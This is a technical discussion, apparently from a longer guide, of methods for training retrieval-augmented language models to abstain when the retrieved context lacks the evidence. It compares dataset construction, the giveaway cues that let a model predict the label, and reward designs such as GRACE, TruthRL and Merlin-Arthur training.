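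In this study, models' responses to insufficient contexts varied with their size. Larger models such as GPT-4o usually answered correctly when the context sufficed, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it didn't. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 often gave wrong answers or abstained even when the context sufficed. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when to abstain, which raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10 percent. Fine-tuning Mistral 3 with sufficiency information was less successful, because the model abstained more but gave fewer correct answers.

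### Cues that give the label away

A giveaway cue has to be a difference between the two contexts, because a feature they share can't help a model predict the label. Each method of building the misleading context tends to introduce its own differences.

| Cue | How it arises | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Deleting the evidence shortens only the misleading context | Delete filler of the same length from the supportive context |
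| Placeholder | A marker such as "..." stands only where the evidence was | Put equally many markers in both contexts |
| Broken coherence | Clause numbers jump from 7.1 to 7.3, or "it" refers to nothing | Make similar cuts in the filler of the supportive context |
| Generated style | A language model wrote the distractors | Include generated passages in both contexts |
| Topic mismatch | The replacement passages are about something else | Choose replacements that score as high in the search |

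To test for cues in general, a developer can train a small classifier to predict the label from the context without the question. Whether a context suffices depends on the question, so in a well-made set the classifier should do no better than chance. Both contexts of a pair, and any others from the same document, should go in the same part of the training/test split. With equal numbers of both kinds and 1,000 test contexts, chance results fall within about 3 points of 50 percent, so a score of 60 percent would be clear evidence of a cue. A classifier based on word counts is also useful because its weights show which words predict the label.

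The classifier can also score high because the questions are too similar. If every question in a set of contracts is about a deadline, the presence of any deadline predicts the label. The classifier is then using the evidence itself, but a model trained on the set could still learn to answer without reading the question. Adding questions about other clauses, with the same contracts as contexts, would correct this.

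The classifier can't detect topic mismatch because it doesn't see the question. The developer can test for that cue by checking how well the retriever's score alone predicts the label. Chance-level accuracy on both tests is reassuring but not conclusive, since a larger model may detect differences that a small classifier misses.

#### A possible case of generated style

Won and colleagues trained a 149-million-parameter classifier to detect passages that interfere with the evidence. A language model wrote these passages at the usual length of documents in the collection, and most were on the right subject. On medical questions, a reranker gave the passages that contradicted the evidence an average rank of 2.2 out of 24, ahead of the passages with the real evidence at 3.7.

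The classifier learned from contradicting passages only. After some further training on astronomy abstracts, it flagged 80 percent of the medical contexts with a contradicting passage. It also flagged every context with an "adversarial" passage, a type designed not to contradict the evidence. For example, for a question about when the United States cut off trade with Cuba, the adversarial sentence is about South Korea starting to import from Africa. The classifier flagged 3 percent of the contexts that lacked evidence and contained only retrieved text.

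Won and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned to detect inconsistencies. But the adversarial passages should contain no contradiction to detect, and the results would look much the same if the classifier had learned to recognise machine-written prose. This could be tested by having the same language model paraphrase genuine passages without changing their content. If the classifier flagged the paraphrases too, it would be responding to the style.

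The safest course is to put the same generated distractors in both contexts of a pair. If only the misleading contexts contain generated text, the model may learn to abstain whenever it recognises the style of generated text, and then answer instead of abstaining when a real search returns distractors that people wrote.

### GRACE and the random split

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed the training data for *GRACE* to avoid giveaway cues. They rejected the obvious method of splitting the questions at random and giving one half passages with the evidence and the other half distractors, because the two halves would be too easy to tell apart. The sufficient contexts would contain no distractors, and the insufficient ones might have little to do with the question.

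They instead start from search results. Five sources each supply five passages per question: BM25, a search by meaning, the same search with a reranker, an "oracle" that returns the known evidence, and a random selection. For each source, the questions are split at random into two equal halves, and a program edits the passages as follows:

- **Sufficient half:** If the evidence passages are missing, they replace the lowest-ranked results.
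- **Insufficient half:** Distractors replace any evidence passages.

The number of passages stays at five, and the other passages keep their order. Finally, the program merges the five sets and removes duplicates.

Each source has its own random split, so a question has a 1 in 16 chance of getting the same label all five times. About 94 percent of questions should therefore have at least one context of each kind before duplicates are removed. The two contexts in a pair may come from different searches, so they match less closely than a contract with and without one clause.

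Some cues could remain, because sets of five passages can still differ in total length, and an evidence passage that the search missed always goes to the bottom of the list. The editing removes only passages that annotators marked as evidence, so an unmarked copy would stay in the context. The context-only classifier could test for the first two problems, and a sufficiency judge could test for the third.

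#### The reward

GRACE trains the model by reinforcement learning. The model writes eight replies to each prompt, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. Each reply must either quote the evidence it relies on or declare the evidence insufficient, and then give a final answer. Abstaining here means clearly warning that the evidence is insufficient, and the model may still offer a guess from memory.

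The reward builds up in stages:

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 |
| Right format, wrong decision about sufficiency | 0.5 |
| Correctly declares the evidence insufficient | 1.5 |
| Correctly treats the evidence as sufficient | 1.5, plus points for the quotation and the answer |

The additional points depend on how closely the quotation matches the marked evidence and how closely the answer matches the reference. A model that treats an insufficient context as sufficient gets only 0.5, even if its answer is right. A model may guess after giving a warning, but the guess earns no points, so the scoring doesn't reward memorising answers.

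#### Results

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA and on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers. Each test context held the top three results of a semantic search, and a question counted as answerable if the search had found its evidence. The table gives the share of answerable questions that each model answered correctly and the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained, both scored by a judging model. The fine-tuned models learned to reproduce target replies for the same training contexts that GRACE used.

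| Model and training | QASPER, correct | QASPER, abstained | HotpotQA, correct | HotpotQA, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompt only | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 62.3% | 67.3% | 84.1% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt only | 70.6% | 30.7% | 27.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 62.8% | 63.0% | 87.5% | 50.5% |
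| Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE | 70.1% | 74.5% | 88.9% | 44.6% |

On QASPER, GRACE sharply increased abstention in both models, with little or moderate loss of correct answers. On HotpotQA, the gains were smaller for Qwen, and Llama still answered more than half of the questions whose evidence was missing, possibly because HotpotQA questions need two passages. A failed search may return one of them, whereas the training contexts in the insufficient half contained neither.

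Methods that trained models only to answer or only to abstain did worse. Qwen3-4B trained with TrustAlign, which favours refusal, abstained on 96.6 percent of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions but correctly answered only 11.5 percent of the answerable ones. When trained with ARENA, whose reward does not account for missing evidence, it abstained on 38.7 percent of the unanswerable questions and correctly answered 90.5 percent of the answerable ones.

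The benefit hardly carried over to a different dataset. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on QASPER and tested it on HotpotQA, it answered 78.0 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 77.8 percent for the prompted model without training. With a reranker added to the search, the trained model scored 83.6 percent and the prompted model 85.0 percent.

#### Where editing the passages did not help

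To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhao and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B on data built in different ways and tested each version on the same 500 HotpotQA questions. The last column shows how closely the model's quotations matched the marked evidence.

| Training data | Correct | Abstained | Overall | Match with marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 91.2% | 59.8% | 78.4% | 45.4 |
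| One retriever, edited passages | 89.5% | 62.3% | 78.4% | 59.7 |
| Several retrievers, unedited passages | 92.2% | 67.2% | 82.0% | 62.6 |
| Several retrievers, edited passages (GRACE) | 91.6% | 66.2% | 81.2% | 70.4 |

The random split did worse than GRACE, as expected. The largest difference was in the quotations, which matched the evidence much less well. The gap in abstention was 6.4 points, or 13 of the 204 unanswerable questions, so the model still learned to abstain with the random split.

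Editing the passages did not help in this test. The model trained on unedited passages handled four more of the 500 questions correctly. Its training set had too few insufficient contexts, which editing was meant to correct, but the ones it had were real retriever failures. The test used one of the same retrievers, so its failures probably resembled those in the training set.

The order reversed with a retriever that was not used in training. The model trained on edited passages handled 83.6 percent of the questions correctly, and the one trained on unedited passages 80.6 percent, a difference of 15 questions. Zhao and colleagues infer that editing mainly helps the model cope with other retrievers. This is plausible, but they tested only one training run per version and one new retriever. A developer who knows which retriever the model will work with should at least include that retriever's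 unedited failures in the training data.

Changing the reward had effects of similar size. Weighting the quotation and the answer equally lowered the overall score to 75.8 percent. Rewarding only exact matches left the overall score at 80.4 percent but reduced the match with the marked evidence to 21.8.

The method also has a practical limitation, which is that it needs marked evidence for every training question.

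### Attention masking and placeholders

Merlin-Arthur training hides sentences by blocking attention to them, so the remaining words keep their positions. Parcalabescu and her co-authors got similar results when they replaced the hidden text with "..." instead. The probability of the correct answer was similar on all three datasets. When they trained the two Llama models on SQuAD 2.0, accuracy, groundedness and the results on Merlin's and Morgana's contexts were also similar.

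This doesn't show that the model ignores the gaps. Merlin and Morgana masked the test contexts in the same way as the training contexts, so a model that abstained partly because it noticed gaps would have scored well with either method. Attention masking may not hide the gaps completely, either. If the visible words jump from position 40 to position 65, a model might detect the jump.

A model can't use gaps in the text to tell Merlin's contexts from Morgana's, because Merlin and Morgana hide the same share of the text. But the gaps do let it tell both kinds from HotpotQA's original contexts, for which it should always give an answer.

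Suppose the three contexts have equal weight and abstention is the only target for Morgana's context, which simplifies the actual training. A model that uses neither the text nor the gaps minimizes its average loss, at 0.92 bits, by answering with probability ⅔. A model that detects only whether there are gaps can always answer on the original context and answer with probability ½ on the other two, which lowers the average loss to 0.67 bits. Training would therefore somewhat reward the model for relying on gaps, which contexts in ordinary use don't have.

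The comparison on SQuAD 2.0 is a poor test of this possibility, because models should also abstain on some of that dataset's unmasked contexts, which weakens the cue. On HotpotQA, the trained models' abstention rate on the originals approached zero, the correct rate for that dataset, but a model that relied on gaps would also rarely abstain on them.

To test directly whether the gaps left by masking make the model abstain, one could take Morgana's contexts for HotpotQA questions, check that the evidence is gone, and show the trained model two versions of each. The first would mask the hidden sentences, as in training. The second would delete them and close up the text, leaving the same visible words without the gaps. If the model abstained on 90 percent of the masked versions and only 50 percent of the closed-up ones, the gaps would account for 40 percentage points of its abstention rate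 on the masked versions. The same comparison on Merlin's contexts would serve as a control, in case closing up the text changes the model's replies for some other reason.

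## Choosing the target answers and the training loss

On a supportive context, the target is the correct answer. On a misleading context, the dataset still lists a correct answer, but the context no longer establishes it. The developer can train the model to abstain, to recall the correct answer from memory, or to do either.

*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Llama-2-13B is asked who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. The model answered correctly from memory, but incorrectly when the search returned a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett. If the training target is abstention, the model should reply that the passage doesn't answer the question, whereas if the target is the correct answer, it should ignore the passage and reply "Steve Burton",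 which is correct but not supported by the passage.

In the supplier case, the model can't recall the answer, so training it to answer "no" when the context lacks the ten-day clause could only teach it to guess.

### Training the model to answer anyway

Yoran and colleagues wanted retrieved text to help when it is relevant and do no harm when it isn't. But adding the top Google result made the released Llama-2-13B model less accurate on two of five datasets, and adding a random passage made it much less accurate on all five.

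RetRobust fine-tunes the model on a mixture of good and bad passages. Each question comes with the top search result, a low-ranked result (about ninth on average) or the top result for a different question, with equal probability. The target is the correct answer in all three cases. For multi-hop questions, the model writes a series of simpler questions and answers, and each step gets its own passage. The training sets were small, with 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and 414 and 500 from two multi-hop datasets.

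With top search results, the trained models did better than both prompted models and models fine-tuned without passages. With random passages, they did about as well as the models fine-tuned without passages, so they had learned to ignore irrelevant text. That is a success for this kind of training, but a model trained on context pairs should abstain in those cases, because a random passage almost never supports the answer.

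Yoran and colleagues saw that such targets could teach a model to hallucinate, so they dropped the single-hop questions that a version of GPT-3 couldn't answer. They acknowledged that the remaining answers might still be neither in the passage nor in the memory of Llama, the model they were training. The GPT-3 model had 175 billion parameters and Llama had 13 billion, so GPT-3 probably knew some answers that Llama didn't. When the passage didn't contain those answers either, Llama could match the target only by guessing. Abstention was never a target, so any probability Llama gave to it increased the loss.

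*RAFT* (2024), a method for adapting a model to one collection of documents, also kept the answer as the target throughout, whether a training question came with the document that answers it plus distractors or with distractors only. This design is reasonable for a fixed collection, where the model can learn some of the content during training, but less suitable for an archive that gains new contracts every week. The Hard training set of Amiraz and colleagues also used the answer as the target.

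Regime Boundary Alignment uses abstention as the target instead. Abstention suits cases where the user needs to know what the documents establish, while answering from memory suits general-knowledge questions, where users mostly care whether the answer is right. GRACE's reward is a compromise that allows the model to guess after a clear warning.

#### Finding out what the model remembers

A developer could also use the correct answer as the target when the model remembers it, and abstention when it doesn't. This requires testing what the model remembers. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 replies to each training question and changed the target to "I don't know" if none was correct. They used this version of R-Tuning, an earlier method, as a baseline for their own.

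The test is lenient. A model with only a 1 percent chance of guessing the answer on each try has about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of getting it right at least once in 256 tries. The question then counts as known, and the model learns to answer it. Requiring correct replies in half of the samples, for example, would exclude most lucky guesses. The labels apply only to the model that produced the samples, and they can become outdated as training changes what that model can answer.

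### When the context states a wrong answer

A contradicting context needs separate treatment. Given the corrupted contract with the twenty-day deadline, the model could follow the text and reply that the notice is in time, give an answer learned in training, or abstain. Each target makes sense in some circumstances.

Following the documents makes sense when they are more reliable than the model's memory, for example when a law has changed since training. Context-DPO, an earlier method, makes models more faithful to the context by training them on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. But a model trained this way will also repeat errors in the documents.

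Abstention is a sensible target when the model can detect a conflict, such as two copies of a contract with different deadlines, but it can't be the target for every altered document. Suppose half the training contracts with a twenty-day deadline are genuine and half are corrupted, and the target is "in time" for the first group and abstention for the second. If nothing else in the text distinguishes them, the model can do no better than chance. A model that did better would have found some trace of the editing.

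#### Keeping the remembered answer

TRACE trains a model to keep its own answer when the retrieved text is wrong. In *Parameters vs. Context*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) build the training data from debates between models. The model to be trained first answers the question without the context, then with it. A stronger model criticises its answers over several rounds, and a third model decides when to stop. Developers run the debates only to build the training data, so the trained model needs no extra computation when people use it.

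A comparison with the reference answer then determines the label for each case:

| Model's answer without context | Retrieved text | Label | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Misleading or irrelevant | Internal | The remembered answer |
| Wrong | Supports the correct answer | External | The answer in the text |
| Correct | Supports the correct answer | Both | The answer they share |
| Wrong | Does not support the correct answer | None | Excluded from training |

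The cases in the last row matter most for abstention. If the retriever misses the ten-day clause, neither the retrieved text nor the model's memory supports an answer. Huang and colleagues exclude such cases because they treat them as a problem of detecting unanswerable questions, so TRACE does not train the model when to abstain.

The loss has one term that raises the probability of the correct answer and another, called unlikelihood, that lowers the probability of wrong answers from the debate. For each token of a wrong answer, the unlikelihood term is −log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. With natural logarithms, this is about 2.3 when p is 0.9 but only 0.1 when p is 0.1, so the penalty falls mainly on wrong answers the model is likely to give.

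Huang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on conflicting sources could make a model stop too early and produce fragments such as "Fort Dear". They added terms to the loss that strengthen the last tokens of an answer and discourage stopping partway. They report that TRACE made models more robust to misleading text and reduced incomplete answers.

What the model learns about choosing between sources is less clear. In both the internal and the external cases, its memory and the text may disagree, and only the reference answer, which the model doesn't see, shows which is right. The model has to rely on how certain its memory is or how plausible the text seems. It may also rely on cues left by whoever wrote the false passages, and tests on false passages made in the same way would not reveal this. If a fact has changed since the model's training, its memory will be out of date even when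 the model is confident in it.

### The Merlin-Arthur loss

Merlin-Arthur training, as Parcalabescu and her co-authors describe it in their paper, accepts either the correct answer or abstention on a misleading context. For each question, Arthur sees the original context, Merlin's and Morgana's, and the loss is

L = 0.25 L(original) + 0.5 L(Merlin) + 0.25 L(Morgana).

The original and Merlin terms are both −log p(correct answer). The Morgana term averages two losses:

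L(Morgana) = −½ log p(correct answer) − ½ log p(abstention).

The researchers chose the weights after small trials. In HotpotQA, every original context contains the answer, so abstention is the target only in half of Morgana's quarter of the weight. Abstention therefore gets one-eighth of the total weight, and the correct answer gets seven-eighths.

#### What the Morgana term rewards

At first sight, the Morgana term seems to reward guessing as much as abstaining. To see why it usually doesn't, suppose that Arthur can't derive the answer and considers ten answers equally plausible. Let r be the probability he gives to abstention. The best he can do with the rest is to divide it equally, so each answer gets (1 − r)/10. His expected loss is

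−½ log r − ½ log((1 − r)/10),

which is lowest at r = ½. Abstention then has a probability of 0.5 and each answer has 0.05. If Arthur gives his single most probable reply, he abstains.

The result also holds when the answers are not equally plausible. Half of the probability goes to abstention, and the other half is divided among the answers in proportion to how likely each is to be correct. The table shows the best probabilities for three situations.

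| What Arthur can tell | Abstention | Likeliest answer | Most probable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers are equally plausible | 0.50 | 0.05 | Abstention |
| The answer is yes or no, and "no" is 90 percent likely | 0.50 | 0.45 | Abstention, narrowly |
| The correct answer is certain | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |

So the term favours abstention strongly when there are many possible answers and only weakly when one of them is a good guess. The supplier question has only two possible answers, yes and no. If the answer to most training questions about late notices were "no", Arthur would be close to a tie between abstaining and answering "no", even without the deadline clause.

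A model with these probabilities will answer half of the time if a developer samples replies at random instead of taking the most probable one. A model also writes its reply one token at a time, so if all the plausible answers begin with the same token, such as the first digit of a year, their probabilities add up on that token. That token can then be as probable as the first token of the abstention, even though each complete answer is much less probable than the abstention.

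When Arthur is certain of the answer, the effect of the tie depends on why he is certain. If Morgana has left the deadline clause in place, the original context and Merlin's context both train him to answer from that clause, so he should answer. If he only remembers the answer, the Morgana term is equally low whether he recalls it or abstains, so it does little to discourage him from answering from memory.

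#### Why accept both replies

Parcalabescu and her co-authors accept both because Morgana sometimes fails to remove the evidence. They argue that if abstention were the only target, Arthur could learn to abstain whenever some of the text was missing. He would give fewer wrong answers but also refuse questions he could answer.

Merlin's contexts already discourage this, since Merlin hides the same share of the text and his loss term has twice the weight of Morgana's. Suppose the evidence remains in 10 percent of Morgana's contexts and abstention is the only target there. Among contexts that contain the evidence, the weight on answering is then 0.75 and the weight on abstaining is 0.025. A model that can't tell who prepared the context does best by answering with probability 0.75/0.775, or about 0.97. If the evidence remained in 40 percent of Morgana's contexts, the probability would still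 be about 0.88.

So abstention could probably be the only target without causing much over-refusal, unless the surviving evidence follows a pattern, such as always appearing in an annex.

In her later post, Parcalabescu treats abstention as the only right reply to Morgana's context, because language models memorise benchmarks and accepting correct answers would reward a model for recalling them. Under this stricter target, any Morgana context that still contains the evidence is mislabelled, so it is more important to check these contexts and to use the single ranking of sentences, which keeps hiding the evidence.

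#### How the weights change the balance

The weights matter most when Arthur can't tell whether the evidence is there. Suppose he has found a possible answer that would be right if Merlin had prepared the context and wrong if Morgana had. Let s be the probability that it was Merlin. With abstention as the only target on Morgana's contexts, the best probabilities for answering and abstaining are in the ratio

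(Merlin's weight × s) : (Morgana's weight × (1 − s)).

If Morgana's term accepts both replies, only half of her weight counts towards abstention. The table shows how large s must be before answering becomes more probable than abstaining. For simplicity, it leaves out the original context.

| Merlin's weight : Morgana's weight | Abstention is the only target | Either reply is accepted |
|---|---|---|
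| 2 : 1 (the ratio in the paper) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 : 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

With the published weights and either reply accepted, Arthur should answer when the chance that the evidence is there exceeds one in five. Doubling Morgana's weight or accepting only abstention would each raise that threshold to one in three. Increasing Morgana's weight therefore reduces unsupported answers but increases over-refusal. Parcalabescu regards the choice as a product decision, since it depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a missing one.

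The weights have little effect when Arthur can read the context reliably. He is then nearly certain whether it contains the evidence, so every threshold in the table leads to the same reply.

### Rewarding replies instead of supplying them

Parcalabescu and her co-authors also ran Merlin-Arthur training with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own replies instead of supplying a target. Arthur replies to each context several times, and a reply earns a reward if it answers correctly on the original context or Merlin's, or abstains on Morgana's. Nobody has to label the replies, because the developer already knows the reference answer and who prepared each context.

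Most methods described below instead give a fixed reward for abstaining, whatever the context contains. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and r for abstaining. If the model has a probability c of answering correctly, its expected reward for answering is c, so answering is better than abstaining only when c is greater than r. With r = 0, the model never gains by abstaining. With r = 0.5, it should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

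The same rule covers rewards on other scales. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer, then answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when c is greater than L/(1 + L). The threshold is 0.5 for L = 1 and 0.9 for L = 9. A developer who considers a wrong answer nine times as bad as a correct answer is good should want the model to answer only when it is at least 90 percent likely to be right.

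#### A third value in the reward

TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above 0.5. Wei and colleagues compared this with a binary reward that gives −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions.

Like GRACE, both versions compare a group of replies to the same question. Their algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes replies with positive values more likely.

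Suppose a model abstains in one reply and answers wrongly in another. The binary reward gives both replies −1, so there is no difference to learn from. The three-valued reward gives them 0 and −1, with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives abstention a value of +1 and the wrong answer −1. In larger groups, abstention is above average whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. This comparison applies the 0.5 threshold without explicitly estimating how likely the model is to be right.

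Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a benchmark for answering questions from retrieved documents. They tested the models on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The table gives averages over the four datasets when the models received retrieved documents. Abstentions are replies that were neither correct nor wrong.

| Training | Llama: correct | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
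|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% | 40.9% | 59.1% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | 37.7% | 35.6% | 26.7% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Three-valued reward (TruthRL) | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning eliminated abstention, and the binary reward nearly did. The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by well over half compared with the binary reward, but it lowered the share of correct answers by 7.8 points for Llama and 10.3 for Qwen. Llama gave more correct answers after this training than its prompted version did, while Qwen gave slightly fewer.

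The extra abstentions were more common on hard questions. On a difficult subset of CRAG that almost no method could answer, the trained Llama model abstained on 84.5 percent of the questions and answered the rest incorrectly. The models trained with the binary reward or ordinary fine-tuning gave wrong answers to nearly all the questions in this subset.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving extra credit for abstaining on questions the model had failed in all 256 samples. This helped with the binary reward but slightly lowered the overall score with the three-valued reward. They suggest the list of failed questions became outdated during training.

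#### What happened when the reward for abstaining changed

To test their choice of 0 for abstaining, Wei and colleagues trained Llama again with −0.5 and 0.5. On the scale where a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 1, the three values correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. These are the results on CRAG:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
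| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 removed 7.5 points of wrong answers and only 1.1 points of correct ones. Raising it further to 0.75 removed 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 points of correct ones. This roughly matches the threshold rule, under which the model should have had a 50 to 75 percent chance of getting the answers removed in the last step right. About 63 percent of them were correct.

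Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but this conclusion depends on how they score the models. Their main measure is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which equals the average reward when abstaining earns 0. On this measure, the three models score 30.8, 37.2 and 34.7. If each abstention counted as half a correct answer, they would score 38.5, 49.2 and 51.6, and the most cautious model would come first.

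#### Being right and having evidence

A drawback of TruthRL's reward for context pairs is that it depends only on whether the answer is correct. If the model sees the passage about Jason Gerhardt and replies "Steve Burton", it earns the full reward. The model therefore learns to abstain when it is unsure of the answer, whether or not the context contains the evidence. Being unsure and lacking the evidence usually coincide on private documents, because a model without the evidence has good reason to be unsure, but they can differ widely on public facts.

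The reinforcement-learning version of Merlin-Arthur training removes this drawback because its reward depends on the context. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 on Merlin's context and 0 on Morgana's, and abstaining gets the reverse. Suppose Arthur assigns probability s to the context being supportive and would answer correctly with probability c if it were. The average reward is then sc for answering and 1 − s for abstaining. Answering is better when s is above 0.5 if c = 1, and when s is above 0.625 if c = 0.6. The reward should therefore make Arthur more cautious on difficult questions without a separate threshold for them.

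This calculation assumes that Arthur sees equally many contexts of each kind. If the original contexts are given as much weight as Merlin's, Arthur should answer in two contexts for every one in which he should abstain, so s starts at ⅔ before he reads anything. A developer who wants a cautious model should account for this when setting the rewards.

### A reward that depends on the question

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applied the r threshold to search agents, models that write their own queries and can search several times before replying. It trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

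Training the released model directly with a fixed reward r failed badly. With r = 0, the model answered 49.3 percent of the questions correctly. With r = 0.05, it abstained 99.9 percent of the time and answered nothing correctly. The threshold rule does not predict this, since a model with a 49.3 percent chance of being right should answer at any r below 0.493.

The comparison of rewards within groups probably explains the collapse. Early in training, the model is still bad at searching, so many groups contain no correct answer. If the model abstains in half of the replies in such a group and is wrong in the other half, the rewards are 0.05 and 0. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns these into +1 and −1, as it would with r = 0.5. The small reward for abstaining therefore has its full effect long before the model can earn the larger reward for a correct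 answer. Once the model abstains in every reply, all the rewards in a group are equal, and it has nothing further to learn from.

The collapse did not occur when the model first learned to search from 5,000 examples written by a stronger model. A developer who uses a fixed reward should therefore check that the model can already answer a reasonable share of the questions with supportive contexts. TruthRL probably avoided the collapse because the prompted Llama model already answered 48.8 percent of the CRAG questions correctly.

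#### Adjusting r to the model's success rate

Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed r with one that depends on the question. They first estimate the probability p that a model trained without abstention answers the question correctly, and set any value below 0.05 to 0.05. The basic reward for abstaining is then

r = 1 − p^γ,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. A lower γ makes abstaining less rewarding. At γ = 0.2, a question with p = 0.5 has an r of 0.13, so answering pays. A question with p = 0.1 has an r of 0.37, so abstaining pays. The two options are equally good at p ≈ 0.25, compared with p = 0.5 when γ = 1.

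A fixed r of 0.25 would put the threshold in almost the same place, but the adjusted reward widens the gap between answering and abstaining. At p = 0.5, answering is ahead by 0.37 instead of 0.25, and at p = 0.1, abstaining is ahead by 0.27 instead of 0.15.

A second adjustment prevents the collapse. The estimates of p also give an expected abstention rate for each batch of questions. For the whole batch, r falls if the model abstains more often than expected and rises if it abstains less often. Suppose the expected rate is 30 percent and the model abstains 65 percent of the time, which is halfway from the expected rate to 100 percent. Then r moves halfway towards −1, so a question with a basic reward of 0.4 ends up at −0.3. A wrong answer still gets a reward of 0, so for that batch guessing is better rewarded than abstaining.

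The table compares fixed and adjusted rewards for the model that had already learned to search. The last column gives the share of correct answers among the questions the model chose to answer.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed, r = 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed, r = 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
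| Fixed, r = 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 69.9% |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.25 | 50.9% | 22.5% | 66.4% |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

With γ = 0.2, the model's share of correct answers fell by 2.3 points and its reliability rose by 10.3 points. Zhang and colleagues combine the two measures in a score called RA-F1, the harmonic mean of the two. It rose from 55.6 to 58.5, compared with 56.1 for the best fixed reward.

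Much of the benefit came from rewarding abstention at all. At similar abstention rates, the adjusted reward with γ = 0.25 gave 2.1 percentage points more correct answers than the fixed reward of 0.2. The adjusted reward made a much larger difference without the preparatory search training, where γ = 0.2 gave 45.9 percent correct answers and 24.6 percent abstentions instead of a collapse.

The reward sets how sure the model should be before it answers, but the model can still overestimate its chances of being right, as the row for r = 0.8 shows. A model that judged its chances perfectly would answer only when it was at least 80 percent likely to be right, so more than 80 percent of its answers should be correct. In fact, 74.7 percent were.

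#### Adding unanswerable questions

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether adding unanswerable questions to the training set could replace a separate reward for abstention, but the results were erratic. Without the preparatory training, the model's abstention rate rose from 6.0 to 52.2 percent as the share of unanswerable questions rose from 10 to 30 percent, and its share of correct answers fell from 48.3 to 30.5 percent. The abstention rate never exceeded 1.8 percent when the model had the preparatory training.

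One likely reason for the second result is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies the model already produces. A model that almost never abstains has few abstentions to reward, no matter how many unanswerable questions it is trained on. A short round of supervised training with abstention as a target would produce some abstentions to reward.

These unanswerable questions had no matching answerable versions, so the experiment didn't test how well context pairs would work. But it shows that a model can be trained on cases that call for abstention without learning to recognise them.

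The batch adjustment would also need to change for context pairs. Zhang and colleagues calculate the expected abstention rate from how often the model answers correctly, but a model may answer correctly from memory even when the context is misleading. If half of the contexts in a batch lack the evidence, the expected rate should be at least 50 percent. With a lower rate, training would penalise the model for abstaining when it should.

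## Fixed pairs or pairs rebuilt during training

A developer can build all the context pairs before training and save them as a dataset, or build each pair during training from the model's current behaviour. Regime Boundary Alignment and GRACE use saved datasets. Merlin-Arthur training builds each pair from the model's current behaviour, so Morgana may hide different clauses of a contract at the end of training than at the start.

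### One Merlin-Arthur training step

Each step starts with a batch of questions, each with its original context and reference answer:

1. AtMan ranks the sentences of each context for Merlin and Morgana.
2. Merlin and Morgana each hide their 60 percent of the sentences, which produces two new contexts.
3. Arthur reads the original context, Merlin's and Morgana's separately, which gives the three losses that make up the weighted total.
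4. An update changes Arthur's weights to lower the total loss, and the changed model then ranks the sentences for later batches.

For the five-sentence contract file, this means five passes to rank the sentences and three contexts to train on.

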